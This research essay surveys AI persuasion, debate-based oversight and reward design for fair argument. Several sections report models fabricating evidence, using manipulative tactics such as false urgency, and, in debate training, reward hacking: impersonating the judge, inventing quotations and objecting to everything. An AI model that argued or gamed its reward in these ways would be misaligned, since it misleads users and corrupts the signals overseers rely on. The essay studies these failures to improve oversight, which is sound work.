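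Models that made false claims more often still weren't more persuasive. In a later experiment, the researchers let newer models invent evidence for the theories. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised it by 16. Grok 4 fell between the two on both measures. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories.

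True claims can mislead too. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. As Rand put it in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop misled in much the same way, by leaving out what it didn't know about a vacuum cleaner's filter.

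The best test of whether facts are needed comes from work on correcting false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had models argue with 2,193 people, most of them about a conspiracy theory they believed, and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The conversations worked about as well when the researchers:

- told participants that the AI would try to change their minds,
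- presented the exchange as a debate,
- told the model to inform and not to persuade,
- roughly halved the length of its replies,
- replaced the conversation with a single tailored message.

The effect weakened greatly only when the model was told to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. If charm or emotional pressure were enough, that version should have done well. The result is less informative about disguised fallacies, which look like reasoning, so the instruction would have removed them too.

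It also shows that persuasion doesn't always require many claims. Halving the length of the replies did little harm here, whereas the models in the contest with the debaters lost about four points when their replies were cut to a fifth of their length. The size of the cuts may partly explain the difference, but the models here were also answering the reasons each person had given for a belief. A few claims that address someone's actual reasons may persuade as well as a long list.

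### What researchers have looked for in the messages

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting unfair moves. In this Google DeepMind study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about policy, money or health, two thirds of them after talking to Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and maligning other people.

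Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a position to argue for and told it not to deceive. The extra manipulation didn't make Gemini significantly more persuasive on policy, though the instruction to manipulate did help on some measures in the money and health tasks.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, which fits the Amsterdam finding that people mark down open pressure. Maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more persuasion. These are correlations, and some may be due to chance because the researchers tested many without correcting for the number of tests. A model might also appeal to fear because a listener is already resisting.

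Other researchers have coded conversations for persuasive style. In *Just the Facts*, a model rated conversations on 16 strategies, and larger drops in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, stories or empathy. The strategies came from asking GPT-4 Turbo how it would talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, so they were unlikely to include unfair ones. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) coded 452 voice conversations for praise, new evidence and hedging.

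None of these schemes has a category for dodging an objection, shifting the burden of proof or misstating the listener's view. A model could do all three while supplying plenty of facts, and these studies would record only the facts. Costello and colleagues have put the conversations from their first conspiracy experiment online, so a researcher could check them for these tactics.

### When is a flood of claims unfair?

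A false claim doesn't by itself break a rule of critical discussion. Suppose a chatbot says a four-day week raised output by 12% at a Danish factory, the user asks for the source, and the chatbot admits it has none and withdraws the claim. It has been inaccurate but not unfair. It would break the burden of proof rule if it answered by listing three more factories, or the starting point rule if it said that everyone accepts the Danish result.

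A large number of claims makes such breaches easier to commit and harder to notice. The unrestricted models in the contest with the debaters made about 37 claims over an average of 6.5 turns, or

37 / 6.5 ≈ 5.7 claims per reply

Under Hamblin's rule for unchallenged claims, a user who questioned one claim in each reply would have conceded about 30 claims by the end, without accepting any of them in the normal sense. A chatbot that then built on those claims would be treating the user's silence about them as agreement.

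No rule limits how many arguments a person may give, however. A long reply doesn't break the freedom rule either, because the reader can still ask about any part of it. A flood of claims is therefore better described as an obstacle to fair discussion than as an unfair move. Whether it becomes unfair depends on how the chatbot responds to objections.

Whether selective evidence is unfair depends more on the chatbot's role. An advocate may open with the strongest points and leave the weaknesses for the other side to raise. A user who thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser has no reason to look for weaknesses, so the chatbot should volunteer them, as a doctor should. Telling users that it is arguing for one side would also help, and in *Just the Facts* this didn't noticeably weaken the arguments.

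Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one reason that matters to a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But they may instead take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. They would then be persuaded by the appearance of evidence, much as people are persuaded by a disguised fallacy because it seems reasonable.

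### Changing a mind and pleasing a rater

A reply can change someone's mind without being the one a rater would choose. In the first conspiracy experiment, arguments for and against the theories moved belief by similar amounts, but people rated the arguments in favour as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and the model that made them as more collaborative. Those people already half believed the theories, so the model was partly agreeing with them. But ratings favoured the debunking model when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations where the model hadn't followed its instructions.

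The two rewards also differ in the length and concessions they encourage. Long, dense replies changed the most minds in the contest with the debaters, but people usually chose the shorter reply in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs. A model that tells an opponent "You're right" has failed to persuade, so a reward for changed minds should discourage the concessions that a reward for approval seems to encourage. Both rewards could still favour dodging objections the model can't answer.

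In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used training data closer to raters' choices. Simulated customers, voters and social media users picked the better of two messages, and two small models were trained on the winners. False or misleading content became more common in most of the tests, though often from a low starting rate. For example, one Llama model misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its sales pitches, up from 2.3%, but disinformation fell in its posts about the news.

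Real people then compared this Llama model's sales pitches with those it wrote before training, and chose the new ones 56.2% of the time. The additional misleading pitches can't explain this preference, because even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the new pitches would have gained only about 0.3 percentage points. People must have liked something else about the new pitches, and misleading claims increased alongside it.

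## Does setting two models against each other expose unfair moves?

An evasive argument often works because nobody points out the evasion. In ordinary preference training, a rater or reward model scores a reply without hearing from anyone who has a reason to find fault with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent. Two models take turns making short statements in favor of different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

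Debate was designed for questions that are too hard for the judge alone, so the judge may know less than the debaters. In later experiments, a weaker model often serves as the judge. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend under challenge than to refute.

### An antagonist with a reason to object

Suppose again that a user asks a chatbot for evidence that a four-day week raises factory output, and it replies that factory staff feel less stressed. A skimming rater may miss the dodge, but in a debate the opponent can write, "The question was about output, and you answered about stress." The judge can confirm this just by rereading the question.

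The opponent plays Ben's part in the argument about free buses, but unlike that argument, a debate ends with the judge's verdict. Neither debater has a reason to concede, because conceding means losing. An unfair move that fools the judge is rewarded as much as a sound argument, so debate gives both sides a motive to try unfair moves even though it makes them riskier.

Some evidence supports the premise. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed, though arguing against their beliefs could make their arguments more elaborate. Early debate experiments had mixed results, with the clearest gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to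 debate made judges more accurate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one answer, which is closer to ordinary preference training, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and it still chose the false statement about two times in five. AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance.

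### How dishonest debaters escaped

The clearest examples of unfair moves come from debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, but informal debates weren't reliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

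The dishonest debaters often evaded questions. When one was asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied, he or she asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Others broke the puzzle down in a misleading way, so that a series of true claims led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when left to attack this breakdown instead of presenting a better one. Judges also found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

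Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed objection, which made it harder to change the subject. A debater could also cross-examine several copies of the opponent that couldn't confer. If the opponent had made an ambiguous claim, the copies might interpret it differently, and the debater could show the judge the inconsistency. Human teams could only approximate this, but a developer can easily copy a model.

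These rules don't help when the opponent can't find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give a deliberately simple example about RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and concludes that it has no prime factors. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

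At that stage, the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This shifted the burden of proof to the opponent, even though the debater who says there are no factors below X ought to support that claim. But demanding more support doesn't solve the problem, because an honest expert may also need a very long argument to justify a correct answer to a layperson, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

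### Rhetoric without a reply

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater gains from rhetoric aimed at human biases. They ran 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first.

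The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate without having read the story. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It was applied equally often to the true and the false accusation, so the shift can't be explained by which accusation was true.

The fallacies included the straw man and begging the question. On their own they moved verdicts by 7.1 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the effect could be chance. None of the other three styles had a significant effect alone either. The plan assigned only 80 people to debates with fallacies. By the same calculation as for the minimal pairs, reliably detecting a shift this large would take about 390. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether fallacies work in debates.

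Liu and colleagues also screened the debates on six AI judges before showing them to people. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one AI judge towards the side using the rhetoric and moved none away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of typical rhetoric.

A more serious limit of the study is that the opponent couldn't respond to the fallacies. To keep the comparison controlled, the researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, which were written before the fallacies were added. The study therefore shows that people can still be manipulated when they read both sides, but not how much it would help if the opponent could respond.

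Telling people about the rhetoric might help, because only 30% could say afterwards which side had used it. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, while those who couldn't chose it 63% of the time. But some of the people who identified the side may have decided against it first and only then judged its arguments biased. People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), so training on such verdicts would partly reward a debater for when it spoke.

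### Objections that a judge can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did let the opponent respond. One model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was free to agree, said whether it did and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The researchers didn't train any of the models.

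With three of the five pairs of models, the critic reduced the judge's endorsements of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, as a share of all answers. The table, calculated from Elasky and colleagues' error rates, shows the results for wrong answers alone and how often critics objected to right ones.

| Debater / judge | Wrong answers endorsed without a critic | Wrong answers endorsed with a critic | Wrong answers the critic caught | Right answers the critic rejected |
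|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 42% | 42% | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 38% | 43% | 63% | 16% |

The critics missed about a fifth to a half of the wrong answers, and in four of the five pairs they seldom attacked a right one. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked less for themselves when there was a critic. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that showed independent checking fell from 82% to 31%.

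In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge falsely replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and it answered a straw man by refuting a different objection that the critic had made earlier.

Critics sometimes argued badly too. One skipped a step when working through a correct program and claimed that the program gave the wrong result. The other model pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty reasoning. Repeating the objection was unfair because the other model had already answered it.

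Further exchanges made little difference to the verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's verdict after seeing only the answer and the critic's first response matched its verdict after the whole debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single independent objection seems to provide most of the benefit. But a computer can check the answers to these problems, and a model that must submit a program has little chance to evade the question.

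### What a critic learns from winning

Training can change how a critic behaves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two roles. It answered a mathematics problem as the solver and responded to the solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

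Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to use authoritative language and write comments as though it were the judge or an opponent. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions included such impersonation. Announcing the judge's approval in advance breaks the closure rule, because an arguer may not decide whether its own defence succeeded.

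With a critic, this behaviour largely disappeared and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The two-point lead comes from only seven training runs, but the lasting accuracy matters more. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

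In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when it submitted one, so a second solution did not have the same effect as an opponent. Seeing two replies side by side may therefore do little to expose a dodge if neither challenges the other.

The critic learned some fair objections, such as pointing out a skipped step or an unjustified claim. It also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. Instructions to argue against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward had more influence on the critic than the request for honesty.

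The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the judge more accurate and improved the solver's first answers, but the rebuttals contained accusations and words in all capitals. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add little. The results may differ because critics trained to win give a solver more false objections to answer.

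The problem was worse in early runs without a word limit, where the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### When the opponent's own moves matter

An opponent is most likely to correct an unfair move when it can point to a specific fault and the judge will check it. Evasion should often be easy to point out, because the opponent can quote the question and show that it wasn't answered. Burden shifting can be just as easy to show if the judge has a record of who claimed what. A misleading framework is harder to show, as the physics debates suggest, because every claim within it may be true.

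If the opponent gains from every objection the judge accepts, sound or not, it is likely to add unfair moves of its own. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree without penalty, and their errors were mostly missed flaws. Kenton and colleagues' critic lost reward by agreeing and learned to object to almost everything. The models and tasks differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, but the change in Kenton and colleagues' critic during training also suggests that the reward encouraged unfair objections.

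In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's conduct mostly doesn't matter in itself, because only the solver's first answer is used after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible, and they accept that it may lie. This is reasonable if the critic's attacks make the solver's first answer more accurate. But they regard the critic's shouting and its claims of "irrefutable" flaws as attempts to exploit the judge.

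But the solver and the critic were the same model, so even if the critic's words are discarded, the model that answers users would have practised nitpicking and refusing to concede. It might do this only when asked to criticise, or it might carry the habit into ordinary disagreements. Kenton and colleagues didn't test this. Training two separate models would avoid the risk but take twice as much memory.

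A hostile critic could also discourage fair answers. If a chatbot admits, "I only know of office trials, so I can't vouch for factories," the critic can easily attack the admission. A careful judge would credit the chatbot for it, but a judge who counted it as a defeat would teach the chatbot to hide what it doesn't know. The mathematics experiments can't show which would happen, because the solver was told that every problem had a solution.

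## Can a model be rewarded for arguing fairly?

A debating opponent that is rewarded for every objection may itself argue unfairly. A developer could instead score each reply for fairness and include that score in the reward. Researchers have already rewarded models for avoiding fallacies, keeping a civil tone and following written principles. None of these rewards seems to cover evasion, burden shifting and reframing together, but the results suggest which parts of a reward that did would be hard to get right.

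### Training a model on fallacies

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to write short arguments for or against a given claim. They started with 1,968 existing arguments, which they assumed to be sound. For each one, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts. The prompt named one of 13 types of fallacy, defined it and gave examples. In one counterpart, ChatGPT wrote that everyone who smokes cannabis will be successful because one smoker was. About 18% of the counterparts were faulty generalisations like this one and 2% were equivocations, proportions that matched those in a collection of fallacies from the web.

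The models first learned to imitate the sound arguments. They then trained on 7,872 pairs, in which the sound argument was the preferred reply and the fallacious one the rejected reply. After training with existing methods such as DPO, the models still produced many faulty generalisations. Mouchel and colleagues suspected that the models weren't learning what was wrong with each rejected argument, so they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

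loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

They call this fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO). The preference loss comes from contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting point. For the classification loss, a small classifier attached to the language model reads the model's internal activity at the end of an argument. It gives a probability to each type of fallacy and to "not a fallacy". If the rejected argument contains fallacy type k, then

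classification loss = −w₀ × ln P(no fallacy | sound argument) − wₖ × ln P(type k | fallacious argument)

The weight wₖ is the share of type k in the training data, and w₀ equals the smallest of these shares. Uncertainty about a faulty generalisation is therefore penalised nine times as heavily as the same uncertainty about an equivocation (0.18 / 0.02). The added term trains the model to recognise fallacies but doesn't penalise it for writing them. The hope is that the same network will then write fewer.

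GPT-4 looked for fallacies in 400 new arguments from each version. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Training | Faulty generalisations | Other fallacies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.5% | 7% | 34.5% |
| DPO | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| CPO | 19.25% | 8.75% | 28% |
| Reward from a fallacy classifier | 17.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| FIPO | 7% | 10% | 17% |

FIPO halved the total, but only by reducing faulty generalisations, the type with the heaviest weight. Other fallacies became slightly more common, though this could be chance. Mistral's total fell from 32.5% to 19.5%, again because of fewer faulty generalisations. On 100 topics from a different source, Llama 2's rate was 45% with FIPO, 63% with CPO and 58% with imitation alone. The added term therefore helped there too, although one existing method reached 44% without it.

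A written instruction may work almost as well as this training. On a separate set of 100 topics, Mouchel and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that hadn't had the training, told it what a fallacy is, gave it two examples and asked it not to commit one. Its fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21%.

People also compared the trained models' arguments with those of the imitation-only version. FIPO won 46% of these comparisons and lost 23%, with the rest tied. CPO won 50% but lost 40%. Leaving out ties, FIPO won about 67% and CPO about 56%. This fits the Amsterdam finding that people mark down fallacies, although the arguments may have differed in other ways too.

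The fallacy counts are less certain, because people found the labels hard to apply. When three people each sorted 200 arguments into the 13 types or "not a fallacy", a majority agreed on only 47% of the arguments. When people saw GPT-4's label and only had to agree or disagree, the majority agreed with it 95.5% of the time, but seeing the label first may have swayed them. Mouchel and colleagues labelled 200 arguments themselves and found irrelevant reasons more often than GPT-4 did. If other judges also overlook irrelevant reasons, they will miss many evasive replies.

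The models in this study had no opponent, so they had no questions to dodge and no opposing position to distort. The results therefore can't show whether FIPO would reduce evasion or burden shifting.

### Rewarding a civil tone

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, had earlier trained a model to rewrite posts from online debates. Two classifiers supplied the reward:

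reward = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness − β × drift

The appropriateness classifier checks for flaws such as toxic emotion, a lack of openness and unclear reasoning. The similarity score measures how close the rewrite is to the original post.

When a model was trained for appropriateness alone, 96% of its rewrites satisfied the classifier, but they had little in common with the original posts. Readers still ranked them first 45% of the time, compared with 20% for rewrites by people. A version that stayed much closer to the originals satisfied the classifier only 37% of the time and came last in about half the rankings. In rare cases, readers complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the author's position, for example by changing "not" to "is". Anyone who replied to such a rewrite would be arguing against a position the author never took.

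In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) rewarded small, separate edits that kept the meaning of each sentence. One round of editing made 42% of the arguments acceptable to the classifier, and 11 rounds made 66% acceptable. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the edits together moved the text away from the original argument. Human judges still ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time.

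A check for reframing therefore needs to compare a reply with what the user first said, because small changes can add up to a different position. In both studies, readers' top choice was a version that had drifted from the original, so their approval can't replace this check.

### Rubrics and developers' written norms

Many newer rewards use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. The judge's instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) come close to a rule against evasion. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the reply contains what the criterion requires, whether it is correct and whether evidence supports it. The judge gives no credit for staying on topic or sounding confident, and gives zero for coverage if the required content is missing. If the criterion were "gives evidence about output in factories", a reply about the wellbeing of factory staff should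 score zero. But someone has to write that criterion, and a general rubric written before the conversation wouldn't include it.

Another recent reward depends on whether a model's arguments lead to the correct verdict. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formal method weighs them to calculate the claim's strength. The model gets the full reward if this strength gives the correct verdict. Otherwise, the reward falls as the strength gets further from the threshold for that verdict. This method requires claims with known answers, and a misleading argument for the correct verdict could get the same reward as a fair one.

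Developers also publish general norms for their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness but allows it to decline openly to answer, which closely matches the distinction between evasion and open refusal. It also tells Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and well-reasoned argument. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, told models not to steer users by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or using selective emphasis. Developers still have to turn such norms into a reward, and even detailed instructions leave much to judgement about what to reward.

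In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. They used only the 89 criteria relevant to their experiments. Their reward is a weighted sum of a judge's scores on these criteria. To set the weights, they asked each of three open models to rank replies using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

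The fitted weight for sycophancy was positive for one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hidden inside a single score, but here Gaebler and colleagues could see it and replace it with a penalty. After training with the penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for kinds of text left out of the training.

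The models remained somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score. A larger penalty can't correct such an error and increases its effect. Gaebler and colleagues also trained only on the best replies from a fixed set, so they didn't test whether a model that kept learning from its own replies would learn to get around the criteria.

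### Reasonable parrots

In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) want chatbots to help people argue instead of handing them conclusions. The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models that predict text without understanding it. A reasonable parrot would give arguments that suit the context, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open. Musi and colleagues base these principles on argumentation theory, including van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules.

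Their prototype is a prompt that instructs a chatbot to play four parrots. One questions the user's starting points, one rebuts arguments, one suggests alternatives and one points out fallacies. In the example, a child asks how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT normally answers with a list of tactics, but with the prompt it first asks why the child needs the phone and what the parents might object to.

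The proposal doesn't include a reward. Its only evidence is a handful of sample dialogues, so we can't tell whether the parrots improve anyone's reasoning. The dialogues also suggest that rewarding a model for asking critical questions could encourage a new kind of evasion, in which it asks questions instead of answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet begins with "Before we discuss strategies", so the child can expect an answer later. But Llama 3.1 only questions the child's reasons and, in the dialogue shown, never suggests how to convince the parents.

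### How well can models judge arguments?

Any reward for fairness depends on how well a judge recognises unfair moves. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. GPT-4.1 did best. These are its average F1 scores when the prompt included four worked examples:

| Skill | F1 |
|---|---|
| Identifying an argument's perspective, such as its stance | 0.66 |
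| Finding arguments and their parts in a text | 0.60 |
| Analysing reasoning, including fallacies | 0.56 |
| Judging quality | 0.48 |

Judging quality was the hardest of these skills, and larger models did only slightly better at it than smaller ones. But this is an average, and scores varied widely between tasks. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 at detecting personal attacks and 0.50 at rating an argument's quality as low, average or high. Part of this gap comes from the number of labels, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. Even so, the gap suggests that a developer should ask the judge specific questions rather than how good an argument is overall.

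Current models would probably do better, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the tests gave models little room to reason. On most classification tasks, Ajjour and colleagues cut off step-by-step answers after 300 tokens and replaced any missing label with a random one. On the reasoning tasks, Qwen3-32B left its reasoning unfinished 78% of the time.

Some of the mistakes also matter less for a reward than for a benchmark. For example, one model correctly identified an argument about hungry, homeless pets as faulty but labeled it irrelevant instead of an appeal to emotion. A penalty for unfair argument would depend on whether the chatbot had failed in a duty to the user, not on the exact name of the fallacy, and ArgBench has no tasks on evasion or burden shifting.

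### A reward built from the rules of discussion

These duties depend on the conversation, so the judge should begin by recording what each party has committed itself to. If a chatbot has said that a four-day week raises output and the user has asked for evidence about factories, the record would be:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claims the chatbot must defend | A four-day week raises output. |
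| Claims the user must defend | None |
| Points that both have accepted | None |
| Questions waiting for an answer | What evidence is there for factories? |
| The chatbot's role | Adviser |

The judge would then check the next reply against this record:

- **Evasion.** Does the reply answer the waiting question, or say openly that it isn't answering?
- **Burden shifting.** If the reply asks the user to prove something, has the user claimed it? Has the chatbot defended its own claim or withdrawn it?
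- **Reframing.** If the reply attributes a position to the user, is that position in the record? If it changes the question, does it say so and give a reason?

For each suspected breach, the judge would quote the words at fault, name the entry in the record and estimate the probability that the reply breaks the rule. With a single check, the reward would be

reward = preference score − w × probability of a breach

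where w is the weight of the penalty. With several checks, each would have its own weight.

Fixed questions like these are probably better than asking the judge to work out what fairness requires. *RewardAnything* (2025) found that written principles generally work better when they set clear priorities and use structured rules. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that GPT-4o wrote itself barely improved its scoring, while a filtered selection of principles improved it considerably.

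The judge should record only what the user has explicitly accepted, because few users would dispute every claim in a long reply. It should also keep the user's original wording to detect gradual reframing. If the user has asked for a one-sided case, the role entry should instruct the judge not to expect a balanced one.

The judge should run only the checks that apply. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound replies and the mistakes are independent, three checks will flag

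1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of sound replies at least once, and ten checks will flag 65%.

A chatbot could also pass these checks by withdrawing every claim as soon as someone questions it. To discourage this, a developer could adapt a method from Gaebler and colleagues, who measured sycophancy by comparing each reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A judge could check whether the chatbot still withdraws its claim when the user asks for evidence without expressing doubt. If it withdraws the claim only when the user sounds doubtful, it is probably trying to please the user. Rewarding accuracy as well would discourage the chatbot from withdrawing correct claims.

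### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose that evasion earns 0.20 more preference reward than a sound reply, about the gap that a 55% preference implies. If the judge catches a share d of evasive replies and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, the average advantage that remains for evasion is

0.20 − w × (d − f)

Training stops favouring evasion once this falls below zero, so the weight must exceed

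w = 0.20 / (d − f)

At that weight, the penalty costs sound replies w × f on average. The table shows both figures for several judges:

| Evasive replies caught | Sound replies flagged | Weight needed | Average loss for sound replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10% | No weight is enough | – |

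If the judge catches only 20% of evasions and flags 10% of sound replies, a penalty large enough to cancel the reward gained by evading takes the same amount from the average sound reply. Disguised evasions could easily be this hard to catch, since Tan and Thien's system found only 19% of the dodges in presidential interviews. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. If the judge still catches 20% of evasions but flags only 2% of sound replies, the penalty can be about half as large, and it takes a ninth as much from the average sound reply.

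If every sound reply lost the same amount, the loss wouldn't affect which of them the model learned to write. But false alarms are likely to fall on some sound replies more than others. Suppose the judge flags 30% of answers that honestly admit uncertainty and 5% of sound answers that don't. With a weight of 2, the honest admissions lose

2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.50

more than the others. Under the idealised formula for the trained policy, with β = 0.1, their odds relative to the other sound answers fall by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. A penalty meant to encourage fair argument would then have taught the chatbot to hide its doubts.

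### Evasions that the judge always misses

The weights in the table depend on the assumption that the judge's mistakes are random, so that every evasive reply runs the same risk of a penalty. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes. When Lukassen and colleagues sent Gemini 3.8 Flash the same prompt twice, it changed only about 1% of its verdicts. If a judge always misses certain evasive replies, those replies keep their full advantage of 0.20 however large the penalty is.

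The same formula gives the final rate of evasion for a model that starts at 20%, with β = 0.1 and a judge that flags 10% of sound replies:

| Evasive replies caught | Weight | Evasion if mistakes are random | Evasion if mistakes are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 0.33 | 20% | 40% |
| 70% | 1 | Under 1% | 38% |
| 20% | 2 | 20% | 62% |
| 20% | 5 | 1% | 62% |

If its mistakes are consistent, a judge that catches 70% of evasions still does some good, because the evasion rate would have reached 65% without it. But evasion still nearly doubles from its starting rate, and increasing the weight beyond 1 hardly helps. At a weight of 1, the judge would go from flagging 22% of replies to flagging almost none, which would wrongly suggest that training had solved the problem.

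Two surveys warn of similar failures. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates rule-based rewards as the most transparent kind but also the easiest to exploit when the rules are badly specified. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that models can exploit whatever a rubric fails to measure.

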